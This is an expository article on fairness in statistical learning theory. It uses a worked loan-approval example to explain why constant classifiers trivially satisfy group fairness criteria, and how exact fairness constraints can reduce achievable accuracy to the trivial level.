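# Why constant classifiers are trivially fair, and how the choice of hypothesis space changes fairness guarantees

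## Background: learning a classifier and measuring group fairness

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as a bank's rule for approving or refusing loan applicants. Group fairness is a family of statistical conditions that compare how often a classifier gives a certain result in different groups of people. The theory of fair learning is about whether a computer program can find, from a limited number of examples, a classifier that is both accurate and fair in this sense. It draws on the mathematics of learning from samples and on an older debate over what makes a decision discriminatory.

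### Classifiers, hypothesis spaces and risk

In the standard setting, the features X are what the bank can see about an applicant, such as income and existing debts. The protected attribute A records which of two groups, 0 or 1, the applicant belongs to. The label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. X, A and Y follow an unknown joint probability distribution P, and the bank's past records are independent draws from P.

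A classifier, or hypothesis, is a rule h that gives each input x a prediction h(x) of 0 or 1. For the bank, 1 means approval. The prediction can still depend on group membership when the features exclude A, because other features often encode it, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out.

A learner is a procedure that takes a training sample and returns a classifier. It does not search through every conceivable rule but chooses from a hypothesis space H, one fixed set of classifiers. H might hold every rule of the form "approve if income exceeds θ", with one classifier for each value of θ. The risk of a classifier is the probability that its prediction is wrong:

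R(h) = Pr(h(X) ≠ Y)

The learner cannot compute R(h) because P is unknown, but it can compute the empirical risk, which is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns a classifier in H with the lowest empirical risk.

### PAC learning

Whether ERM or any other method deserves trust depends on how the classifier does on new cases. The usual standard is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In words, a learner succeeds if, given enough examples, it will very probably return a classifier almost as good as the best one in H, whatever the distribution happens to be. The precise version, as Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, gives it in lecture notes, is a statement about one learner L and one hypothesis space H. There must be a function m(ε, δ) such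 that for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution P, and every sample S of n ≥ m(ε, δ) independent draws from P,

Pr( R(L(S)) ≤ min R(h) + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the minimum runs over all h in H. (This is the "agnostic" version, which does not assume that H contains a perfect classifier.)

The definition fixes the learner before the distribution, so a single learner must work for every P, and the number of examples it needs may not depend on P. Its error is judged relative to that of the best rule in H. If that rule is wrong 40% of the time, a learner that is wrong 41% of the time can meet the standard.

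For a finite H the proof that ERM succeeds is short. Suppose the sample is large enough that every classifier in H has an empirical risk within ε/2 of its true risk. The classifier that ERM returns then has a true risk at most ε/2 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best classifier in H, which in turn is at most ε/2 above that classifier's true risk. The two halves add up to ε. To find how large the sample must be, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, bound the chance of a misleading sample for each classifier separately and add up the chances. The result is that

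n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

examples are enough, where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. With a thousand classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 8,478 examples. With a million classifiers it is 14,004, so H can grow a thousandfold while the bill rises by about two thirds.

When H is infinite, its size can instead be measured by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of points on which classifiers in H can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The income rules have VC dimension 1 because they can approve or refuse any single applicant, but no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer.

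For classifiers with two possible predictions, Sutherland proves that H is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that ERM is then a successful learner. If the sample is no larger than half the VC dimension, then for any learner there is a distribution on which H contains a perfect classifier but, with probability at least 1/7, the learner picks a classifier that is wrong more than an eighth of the time.

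A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return a classifier from outside H, provided that its risk is within ε of the best in H. This extra freedom can reduce the number of examples needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) surveys earlier results showing that, when H contains a perfect classifier, improper learners can use fewer examples, by a logarithmic factor, than ERM or any other proper learner needs in the worst case. In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) settled the sample size for agnostic learning, up to constant factors, with a learner that is also improper in general. For accuracy, then, properness mostly affects how many examples are needed. For fairness, it also matters which classifiers H contains, because a proper learner can return only those.

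### Three criteria on one loan table

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, 200 from group 0 and 800 from group 1. Half of group 0 and three quarters of group 1 would repay. The bank uses an ordinary, imperfect classifier. We treat these applicants as the whole population, so shares are probabilities.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 100 | 600 |
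| Would repay, and approved | 75 | 540 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 100 | 200 |
| Would default, but approved | 25 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The classifier refuses 25 + 60 people who would repay and approves 25 + 100 who would default. That makes 210 mistakes, so R = 0.21.

Demographic parity holds when both groups receive the prediction 1 at the same rate. Exact equality is rare in practice, so Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, a study of fair learning when an adversary has tampered with the training examples, work with the size of the gap. The fairness deviation for demographic parity is

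D_par(h) = | Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) |.

D_par ranges from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (the classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other). The bank's classifier has D_par = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

Equal opportunity is the same comparison among people whose true label is 1. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed it, had in mind that people who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one in the first place. The deviation is

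D_opp(h) = | Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) |,

which for the bank is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

Equalized odds, from the same paper, is stricter. Both groups must have the same true positive rate and also the same false positive rate, the share of eventual defaulters whom the classifier approves. There are two gaps to watch, and Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, take the larger:

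D_odds(h) = max over y = 0, 1 of | Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) − Pr(h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) |.

At the bank, the false positive rates differ by 0.25 and the true positive rates by 0.15, so D_odds = 0.25. Absolute gaps like these are still the usual measure of fairness. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, 2026) extend them to several groups and several possible predictions by taking the largest gap between any two groups. They note that practitioners commonly choose a threshold below which they count a model as fair enough.

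The three numbers measure different things, so they can disagree even for a perfect classifier. If the bank could foresee every repayment, it would approve 50% of group 0 and 75% of group 1. D_opp and D_odds would then be 0, but D_par would be 0.25, only slightly below the 0.30 of the classifier that makes 210 mistakes. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity because a perfect classifier can violate it. They also object that a bank could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. But demographic parity needs no labels, so an auditor can check it where labels are missing or reflect past discrimination.

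An identity that Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use connects the rows of the table. In each group,

approval rate = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate),

where p is the share of the group that would repay. For group 1 this is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80. Now give group 0 the same true and false positive rates as group 1. Its approval rate rises to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70, and a gap of 0.10 remains that comes from the repayment rates alone.

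Bargh and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with a hypothetical mortgage lender, where 33% of 6,000 experienced workers and 10% of 2,000 young workers repay on time. One of their classifiers selects 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each group who repay on time, so it satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity exactly. But among workers who fail to repay on time, it selects 10% of the experienced workers and about 26% of the young workers, so it violates equalized odds.

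### Rare groups

All three deviations use conditional probabilities, which are undefined when the condition has probability zero. Konstantinov and Lampert therefore assume that Pr(A = a) > 0 and Pr(A = a, Y = 1) > 0 for both groups, meaning that each group contains some people whose true label is 1. Equalized odds also requires Pr(A = a, Y = 0) > 0 for both groups. The loan table meets all these conditions because its rarest combinations of group and label each make up a tenth of the applicants.

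Woodworth and colleagues explain that comparing shares of the whole population is a poor way to avoid this problem because, unlike conditional rates, those shares can hide harm to a small group. People in group 0 who would repay are 10% of all applicants, so a classifier that refused every one of them could change a population share by at most 0.10. For a rarer group, the change would be close to zero.

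The price is data. To tell an exactly fair classifier from one with D_odds of at least α, with probability above 1 − δ, their test is sure to work once the sample exceeds

16 ln(32/δ) / (α² p_min),

where p_min is the probability of the rarest combination of group and label. For the bank, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is a little over 103,000 records. If the four combinations were equally common it would be about 41,000. These are sufficient numbers and probably generous ones, but the dependence on the rarest combination is real: a gap between two rates is only as well estimated as the worse of the two.

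### Trading error against unfairness

A learner that cares about both risk and fairness needs some way to compare classifiers that differ in both. One way is to fix a number λ ≥ 0 and minimise the weighted objective

R(h) + λD(h),

where D is the deviation for whichever criterion applies. Konstantinov and Lampert leave the choice of λ to whoever deploys the system, since it depends on legal and ethical considerations that no theorem supplies. Under demographic parity the bank's classifier scores 0.21 + 0.30λ. Suppose H also contains a more cautious classifier with risk 0.25 and deviation 0.10, which scores 0.25 + 0.10λ. The first wins if λ is below 0.2 and the second if λ is above it.

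The other way is to compare risk and deviation separately. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both and strictly better on one. The Pareto front consists of the classifiers in H that no member of H dominates. It includes both of the bank's options and, if H contains one, a third classifier with risk 0.24 and deviation 0.20. No value of λ would select this third classifier. At λ = 0.2 it scores 0.28 while the other two each score 0.27, and at any other value at least one of them still scores lower than it does. The weighted objective can therefore miss reasonable compromises that the Pareto front includes.

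These definitions let us state PAC-style guarantees about D, and researchers have begun to prove them. For example, *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives bounds that relate the fairness gap on a training sample to the gap in the population. These guarantees differ in kind from guarantees about R. A risk close to the best in H means that the predictions match the labels about as well as H allows, whereas a deviation close to 0 means only that two rates are nearly equal. The rates may be equal at 0.8 or at 0.1, and for good or bad reasons.

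## Why a constant classifier is perfectly fair, and by which criteria it is not

The easiest way to make two groups' rates equal is to give everyone the same chance of approval. A constant classifier does this by predicting 1 with the same probability c for every input. Always-1 approves every applicant (c = 1), always-0 refuses every applicant (c = 0), and a fair coin approves each applicant with probability 1/2 (c = 1/2).

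To prove that such a classifier is perfectly fair, let E be any event of positive probability that depends only on A and Y, such as "A = 0" or "A = 1 and Y = 1". Then Pr(h(X) = 1 | E) = c. Every rate in D_par, D_opp and D_odds has this form, so each deviation is |c − c| = 0. This holds for every distribution P for which the conditional probabilities exist.

On the loan table, always-1 has an approval rate, a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 1 in both groups. It wrongly approves the 300 people who default, so R = 0.30. For always-0 all three rates are 0, and it refuses 700 people who would repay, so R = 0.70. For the fair coin all three rates are 0.5, and R = 0.50. A coin that approves with probability c has risk 0.7 − 0.4c, so no coin has lower risk than always-1. The bank's ordinary classifier is more accurate than any of these, with R = 0.21, but its deviations are 0.30,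 0.15 and 0.25. If H contains always-1, minimizing the weighted objective for demographic parity selects it over both the bank's classifier and the more cautious one (risk 0.25, deviation 0.10) when λ exceeds 0.5.

### Only constants are fair under every distribution

Any classifier h that is not constant has two inputs x and x' with h(x) = 1 and h(x') = 0. Let P put all of group 0 at x and all of group 1 at x', with half the population in each group and every label equal to 1, meaning that everyone would repay. The classifier approves all of group 0 and none of group 1, so D_par = 1. D_opp compares approval rates only among people who would repay, which here is everyone, so it is also 1. D_odds also requires some defaulters in each group. If half the people at each input default, the true positive rates and the false positive rates both differ by 1 between the groups.

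For a randomised classifier, where h(x) is the probability of predicting 1, the same construction gives a deviation of |h(x) − h(x')|. No distribution can produce a deviation larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values of h, because each group's rate is an average of those values. For a deterministic classifier, that difference is 0 if the classifier is constant and 1 otherwise, so in the worst case it is either perfectly fair or as unfair as a classifier can be.

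This construction assigns people to groups freely, which makes sense when the features don't determine group membership. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves a version for demographic parity in which the input fixes the group. The proof needs two inputs from different groups that receive different predictions. Such a pair always exists. If h is constant on group 0, some input with the opposite prediction must lie in group 1. If h takes both values on group 0, any member of group 1 can be paired with a member of group 0 who gets the opposite prediction.

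A regulator cannot transform a dataset once and guarantee that every classifier later trained on it will be fair, unless the transformation makes everyone indistinguishable. If any two people remain distinguishable, a non-constant classifier is still possible, and there is a population on which that classifier badly violates demographic parity.

Lechner and colleagues also consider the case where each input's true label is fixed and only the mix of people can change. Equalized odds then has two exceptions that demographic parity does not have. A classifier that matches the true labels everywhere stays fair on every population, and so does one that is wrong about everybody. If the labels are not all the same, then for any other non-constant classifier they find a population on which the average of its two error-rate gaps is at least 0.5, though their proof counts an error rate as zero when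 a group has nobody with the relevant label.

### How strict the worst-case test is

Suppose the bank approves everyone except people who went bankrupt in the past year, and only four of the 1,000 applicants did. If all four are in group 0, D_par is 4/200 = 0.02. If all four would also repay, D_opp is 4/100 = 0.04. Each deviation compares the approval rates of two sets of people, and it is at most the probability of the exceptional inputs divided by the probability of the rarer set. A classifier that differs from a constant on a few inputs is therefore nearly fair on any distribution where those inputs are rare and neither set is tiny.

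It still fails the worst-case test, because in some possible population everyone in group 0 is recently bankrupt and nobody in group 1 is. The test depends only on whether exceptions exist, regardless of how common they are.

A population like that is far-fetched, but smaller changes are common. Lechner and colleagues point out that the pool of loan applicants varies with the lender, the branch, the sum requested and the date. So milder tests, where only some features of the distribution may change, are also worth considering.

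Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, vary the groups' relative sizes while keeping everything within each group fixed. The bank's overall approval rate would then range from 0.50, with everybody in group 0, to 0.80, with everybody in group 1. They prove that the width of this range always equals D_par. The overall approval rate therefore stays the same for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, whether or not it is constant.

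In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) let each group's base rate (the share of the group whose label is 1) change. They assume that within each group, the mix of features stays the same among people who would repay and among those who would default. A classifier's true and false positive rates in each group therefore don't change, so if it satisfies equalized odds before the shift, it still does afterwards.

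Demographic parity is more fragile because it can break when a group's base rate changes. Take a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.5 in group 0, and rates of 0.8 and 0.4 in group 1. On the loan table, it approves 70% of each group. If a recession cuts group 0's base rate from 0.5 to 0.3, that group's approval rate falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is 0.08 below group 1's.

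Asiaee and Aryan show that, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other, demographic parity continues to hold only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate in each group. Constant classifiers meet this condition. So might a rule based on the day of the month the applicant was born, which isn't constant but is just as uninformative about repayment. Even under this much less demanding test, no useful classifier keeps demographic parity under all such changes.

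### A learner that ignores its data

A learner sees a sample from P before it chooses a classifier, so it may return a different classifier for each population, as long as that classifier is fair there. The converse therefore does not force it to return a constant, but a constant is always enough. A learner that ignores its sample and returns always-1 needs no examples and, with probability 1, produces a classifier with deviation 0 for every P. It therefore meets any PAC-style guarantee that concerns D alone. Konstantinov and Lampert add that it stays perfectly fair even if an adversary tampers with the training data, since the data does not affect what it returns.

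The same shortcut works for individual fairness, a family of conditions that compare pairs of people instead of group averages. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) introduced the best-known version. It starts from a metric d(x, x'), a number that records how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and requires similar people to have similar chances of each outcome. With two possible predictions the condition is

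|h(x) − h(x')| ≤ d(x, x') for every pair x, x',

where h(x) is again the probability of predicting 1. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may have approval probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, but not 0.6 and 0.8. For a constant the left side is 0, so the condition holds under every metric.

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, study learners that must satisfy a relaxed form of this condition on the whole population. The relaxation allows a small share of randomly drawn pairs to violate the condition and adds a little slack to the distance. They remark that a predictor that ignores its input always satisfies the condition, even without the relaxation. In their view, the problem becomes interesting only when the learner must also be accurate.

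A non-constant classifier can also be perfectly fair under a given metric, on every distribution, if it classifies two people differently only when the metric places them far enough apart. Only constant classifiers are perfectly fair under every metric, because for any two people, some metric places them arbitrarily close together.

Under mild cryptographic assumptions, Rothblum and Yona also construct a task that a simple linear predictor solves with perfect fairness and perfect accuracy. Yet any polynomial-time learner that must be perfectly metric-fair can find only a trivial predictor for it, with error approaching 1/2. The relaxed condition removes this limitation for that task.

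### Calibration and equal error rates

Constants do less well on criteria that involve the groups' base rates, which on the loan table are 0.5 and 0.75.

Calibration within groups applies to a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. It requires that, among the people in each group who receive a score of s, a share s repay. A constant score c is therefore calibrated for a group only if c equals that group's base rate. The base rates are 0.5 for group 0 and 0.75 for group 1, so no constant score is calibrated for both. The overall repayment rate of 0.70 is calibrated for the population as a whole, but it is 0.20 too high for group 0 and 0.05 too low for group 1. Always-1, read as a score of 1, would be calibrated only if everybody repaid.

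*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric version. For each group, it plots the generalised false positive rate (the average score among people who would default) on the horizontal axis and the generalised false negative rate (the average of 1 minus the score among people who would repay) on the vertical axis. A constant score c sits at the point (c, 1 − c), so the constants form the line on which the two rates add up to 1. Calibrated scores for a group with base rate p lie on a line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p. The two lines cross only at c = p.

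Calibration does allow a separate constant for each group. A score of 0.5 for everyone in group 0 and 0.75 for everyone in group 1 is calibrated in both groups, although it doesn't distinguish between members of the same group. If the bank approved people at random with these probabilities, all three deviations would be 0.25.

Pleiss and colleagues use such scores to adjust other classifiers. Suppose a lender has the best available calibrated score for each group and wants to equalise the false negative rates without losing calibration. When this is possible, the best method is to take the group with the lower rate and replace the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate, which discards information about those members. The researchers expect most practitioners to object to this, especially in health care or criminal justice.

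Equal error rates, or error parity, means that Pr(h(X) ≠ Y) is the same in both groups. Always-1 is wrong about 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1, and always-0 is wrong about 50% and 75%, so both have a gap of 0.25. For a coin with approval probability c the gap is

|1 − 2c| × |p_0 − p_1|,

where p_0 and p_1 are the base rates. When the base rates differ, every constant fails except the fair coin, which is wrong half the time about everybody.

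Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) note in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that error parity is not commonly used because it counts false positives and false negatives equally. A lender could satisfy it by wrongly refusing applicants in one group as often as it wrongly approves them in the other.

### Predictive parity and sufficiency

Predictive parity concerns what a prediction is worth to the person who relies on it. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved people who would repay, and in the narrower version of the criterion this share must be the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p,

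PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For a constant with c > 0 the two rates are equal and cancel, which leaves PPV = p. Always-1 therefore has a PPV of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.75 in group 1. For always-0 the formula becomes 0/0, because nobody receives an approval whose worth one could measure.

Berk and colleagues illustrate both kinds of constant classifier with hypothetical risk predictions, where label 1 means failure, such as a new arrest. In one example, a tool predicts failure for all 500 men and 50 women, and 80% of each group do fail. Every parity they check holds. If 100 more men who fail are added, the prediction is right for 83% of men and still 80% of women, while the false positive and false negative rates don't change. In another example, a tool predicts failure at random with probability 0.30. If the women's base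 rate is 0.29 instead of 0.80, a prediction of failure is right for 80% of the men who receive it but only 29% of the women, though the error rates still match.

A wider version of predictive parity also compares the false omission rate, the share of refused people who would have repaid. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses this version and defines it only for non-constant classifiers, since always-1 has no refusals and always-0 has no approvals.

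They distinguish it from sufficiency, the condition that among people with the same prediction, the share with label 1 is the same in every group. For non-constant classifiers the two conditions normally coincide. But sufficiency applies only to combinations of prediction and group that occur, so it can still be checked for constant classifiers. Always-1 and always-0 both fail it on the loan table, because everyone gets the same prediction but one group repays at a rate of 0.5 and the other at 0.75.

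The same clause also lets some strange rules satisfy sufficiency. For example, suppose the bank refuses everyone in group 0 and approves everyone in group 1. Each prediction then occurs in only one group, so there is no other group to compare it with.

A rule that is constant in only one group can also satisfy sufficiency. For example, the bank could refuse everyone in group 0, half of whom would repay, and refuse 200 people in group 1, 100 of whom would repay. Sufficiency holds because half of the refused applicants in each group would repay, and only group 1 has approvals, so there is no repayment rate among approved applicants in group 0 to compare.

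The table compares these rules with the bank's ordinary classifier.

| | Always-1 | Always-0 | Fair coin | Bank's classifier | Predict the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| D_par | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| D_odds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Gap in PPV | 0.25 | undefined | 0.25 | 0.09 | undefined |
| Sufficiency | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |

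Benger and Ligett therefore exclude rules that are constant in either group from their main analysis and treat them in an appendix. Useful classifiers can still remain. On FICO credit scores, the most accurate unconstrained rule has an accuracy of 0.8819, with a PPV of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for black borrowers. Their algorithm finds a non-constant rule with a PPV of 0.91 and a false omission rate of 0.23 in both groups, at an accuracy of 0.8676. On other data such a rule may not exist, and then only degenerate rules satisfy sufficiency.

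### Whether failing constants makes a criterion better

A fairness criterion chosen to rule out constant classifiers because they are useless may still let them pass in some populations, even though they are no more informative there. When groups have equal base rates, always-1 has no gap in error rates or PPV. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) points out that one score for everybody can then also satisfy calibration and equalise the average score across groups, both among people with label 1 and among people with label 0.

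The criteria that exclude constants also allow other trivial rules. The fair coin satisfies error parity, and a separate constant score for each group satisfies calibration. Sufficiency permits the rule that predicts group membership. That rule is as unfair as possible by all three original measures and has the same risk as always-1 on the loan table.

When base rates differ between groups, requiring both equalized odds and calibration rules out every constant classifier, but also every other classifier that ever makes a mistake. Equalized odds requires both groups to sit at the same point in the diagram of Pleiss and colleagues, while calibration keeps each group on its own line. With different base rates, those lines meet only at the origin, where every prediction is certain and correct.

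Always-1's failure to satisfy predictive parity can still matter. If default does lasting damage to borrowers, a bank that lends to everyone harms half of group 0 and a quarter of group 1, a difference that equalized odds does not measure. This objection is about the harm, so it applies equally to a non-constant classifier with the same gap. It seems better to choose a fairness criterion for the harm it measures, and to exclude useless classifiers with a separate accuracy requirement.

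## When exact fairness leaves only constant classifiers

Only constant classifiers are fair under every distribution, but a bank deals with one population at a time, and a non-constant classifier can be exactly fair for that population. In some populations, though, no exactly fair classifier is more accurate than a constant one, even if the bank may use any rule. In others, a more accurate fair classifier exists, but a further requirement, such as protecting the privacy of the people in the training data, prevents the bank from obtaining it.

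### Trivial accuracy

Trivial accuracy is the accuracy of the best constant classifier:

τ = max{ Pr(Y = 0), Pr(Y = 1) }.

Guessing at random does not raise τ, the accuracy of the better constant classifier, because the accuracy of random guessing always lies between those of always-0 and always-1. On the loan table, τ is 0.70, and the bank's ordinary classifier is more accurate, at 0.79.

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, call a classifier non-trivial if its accuracy is above τ. This is a weak requirement, but in some populations no classifier meets it, fair or unfair. If every kind of applicant is at least as likely to repay as to default, no policy is more accurate than approving everybody. Pinzón and colleagues prove that the only other such case is the reverse, where no kind of applicant is more likely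 to repay than to default. Fairness can therefore reduce the best achievable accuracy to the trivial level only where some kinds of applicant are more likely to repay and others are more likely to default.

### A population where approving everyone is the best fair policy

Their main example has one yes-or-no feature x and two groups. Scaled to 800 loan applicants, it looks like this:

| Feature x | Group | Applicants | Would repay | Repayment rate |
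|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 135 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

Of the 800 applicants, 520 would repay, so τ = 0.65. The Bayes classifier, which predicts the more likely label for each kind of applicant, is the most accurate classifier possible. It refuses the 300 people in the first row and approves everyone else. It classifies 165 of those 300 correctly, compared with 135 for always-1, so it makes 30 more correct decisions and has an accuracy of 550/800 = 0.6875.

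Those refused include 135 of the 210 people in group 0 who would repay, or 64%. Nobody in group 1 is refused, so D_opp is 0.64.

The bank can close this gap in two ways. It can approve the first row, which gives up the 30 decisions and leads back to always-1. Or it can refuse 64% of the people in group 1 who would repay, about 199 of them. But at least three in four applicants of every kind in group 1 repay, so refusals there are mostly mistakes. The bank loses the least accuracy by refusing all 200 people in the second row and about 62 in the last row, but it still makes 137 fewer correct decisions, and its accuracy falls to about 0.52.

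Compromises between the two don't help. Under equal opportunity, the bank must refuse the same share r of the people who would repay in each group. In group 0 it gains at most 30 correct decisions for every 135 such people it refuses, or 46.7r in total. In group 1 it loses at least 100 for every 150 it refuses, or 206.7r in total. The net loss is at least 160r, so the best choice is r = 0, which means approving everyone. This holds even if the classifier can randomise and use group membership. Non-constant fair classifiers exist in this population, but all are less accurate than always-1.

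If the bank tolerates a D_opp of up to α, it can refuse a few people in the first row and leave its decisions for group 1 unchanged, which raises its accuracy by about 0.058α. With α = 0.05, it would refuse 23 of the 300 people in that row, chosen at random, and its accuracy would be 0.653. To get the full gain in accuracy, it would have to tolerate a D_opp of 0.64.

Pinzón and colleagues show that this gradual improvement is typical when randomised classifiers are allowed. In any finite population, the combinations of error and opportunity gap that these classifiers can achieve form a convex polygon, so the best accuracy cannot jump as soon as the tolerance rises above zero. A deterministic classifier, however, has to treat all 300 people in the first row alike. The only deterministic rule more accurate than always-1 here is the Bayes classifier, so a bank restricted to deterministic rules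 gains no accuracy from a tolerance below 0.64.

### The general theorem and uncertain labels

Pinzón and colleagues prove that similar examples exist for any ordinary set of inputs with at least two members, from a pair of points to a whole space of real-valued features. For each such set, there is a population in which every combination of input, group and label can occur, but no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity has an accuracy above τ. The theorem does not show that such populations are common.

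The proof divides the population into three blocks. Group 0 has a weak block, whose repayment rate q_1 is below 1/2, and a strong block, whose rate is above 1/2. Group 1 is a single block with rate q_3 above 1/2. Always-1 is more accurate than always-0, and two further conditions hold:

- q_1 + q_3 ≥ 1
- the share of the population that is in group 0 and would repay is less than q_1 times the share that is in group 1.

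Under the first condition, each refusal in group 1 lowers accuracy by at least as much as a refusal in the weak block raises it. Under the second, equal opportunity requires the bank to refuse more people in group 1 than in the weak block. Refusing people therefore never raises overall accuracy.

In one randomly generated population, group 1 makes up 77% of the people, and 89% of its members repay. The weak block makes up 13% of the population, and only 27% of its members repay. The always-1 classifier, which lends to everyone, is right about 81% of the time, and the Bayes classifier about 87%. Under exact equal opportunity, the most accurate policy is to lend to everyone, including the weak block, so the Bayes classifier's extra accuracy is lost.

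The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the 800 applicants above violate the second one. The bookkeeping used for that example gives an exact test for a finite population where always-1 is the better constant. Let N_a be the share of the population that is in group a and would repay, and let q_a be the lowest repayment rate of any kind of applicant in group a. To refuse a share r of the people in group a who would repay, the bank must refuse at most rN_a/q_a people, and rN_a of those refusals are mistakes. Adding up the gains and losses shows that no equal-opportunity classifier beats always-1 exactly when

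N_0/q_0 + N_1/q_1 ≤ 2(N_0 + N_1).

For the 800 applicants the left side is 1.10 and the right side is 1.30.

The test also shows why the theorem needs labels that the inputs do not fully determine. If the inputs determined every label, some kinds of applicant would be certain to default. Their repayment rate would be 0, and the left side would be infinite. The bank could refuse them without turning away anyone who would repay, so its true positive rate would stay at 1 in both groups. Hardt and colleagues had this case in mind when they presented equal opportunity as compatible with a perfect classifier. When labels are uncertain, refusing weak applicants always turns away some who would have repaid, and if weak applicants are concentrated in one group, the harm is concentrated there too.

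Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity, so it leaves only trivial accuracy in these populations too. Demographic parity can do so even when labels are certain. Suppose everyone in group 1 would repay and everyone in group 0 would default. A classifier that approves a share c of each group is right with probability

c × Pr(A = 1) + (1 − c) × Pr(A = 0),

which is never more than τ.

Pinzón and colleagues also show that this problem cannot arise for equal opportunity if each group contains some people who will probably repay and some who probably won't. The bank can then start from the most accurate constant classifier and change its decision for a few people in each group. Each change raises its accuracy, and the bank can keep the true positive rates equal by choosing how many decisions to change in each group.

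Among the 800 applicants, nobody in group 1 has a repayment rate below 1/2. Suppose the bank learns to recognise 20 people in the second row whose rate is 0.4. Refusing them adds four correct decisions and turns away eight people who would repay, or 2.6% of the people in group 1 who would repay. To turn away the same share in group 0, the bank refuses 12 people from the first row, which adds about one more correct decision. The best exactly fair classifier is now slightly more accurate than a constant one, with an accuracy of 0.6565 compared with 0.6925 for the Bayes classifier.

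This condition is not necessary. A later version of the paper, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024), characterises when the two are compatible. The 2021 version left open whether populations that force trivial accuracy must already be unfair in some sense. If they must, that would be a further argument for equal opportunity as a criterion, according to the 2021 paper.

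### Noise aimed at one group

In these examples, the fair classifiers are less accurate than a constant classifier. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) gives an example in which the constant classifiers are the only fair ones.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and half the applicants in each would repay. The bank sees one signal for each applicant, "good" or "bad", but not the applicant's group. In group 0 the signal is always right. In group 1 it is wrong with probability 2ε, where ε is between 0 and 1/2. A bank that follows the signal has risk ε.

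Let p_good and p_bad be the probabilities that the bank approves an applicant with each signal. Defaulters in group 0 always have a bad signal, so their approval rate is p_bad. Defaulters in group 1 sometimes have a good one, so theirs is

(1 − 2ε) p_bad + 2ε p_good.

Equalized odds requires the two rates to be equal, so 2ε(p_good − p_bad) = 0. Since ε is positive, p_good must equal p_bad. The bank therefore has to ignore the signal, and its risk is 1/2 whatever constant it chooses.

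The amount of noise makes no difference. If the signal were wrong for only one person in a thousand in group 1, exact equalized odds would still leave the bank doing no better than a coin toss. If the same noise were spread evenly over both groups, the bank could follow the signal, satisfy equalized odds and have risk ε. Van Rooyen points out that the best unconstrained classifier has the same risk in both situations, so ordinary risk can't be used to tell them apart.

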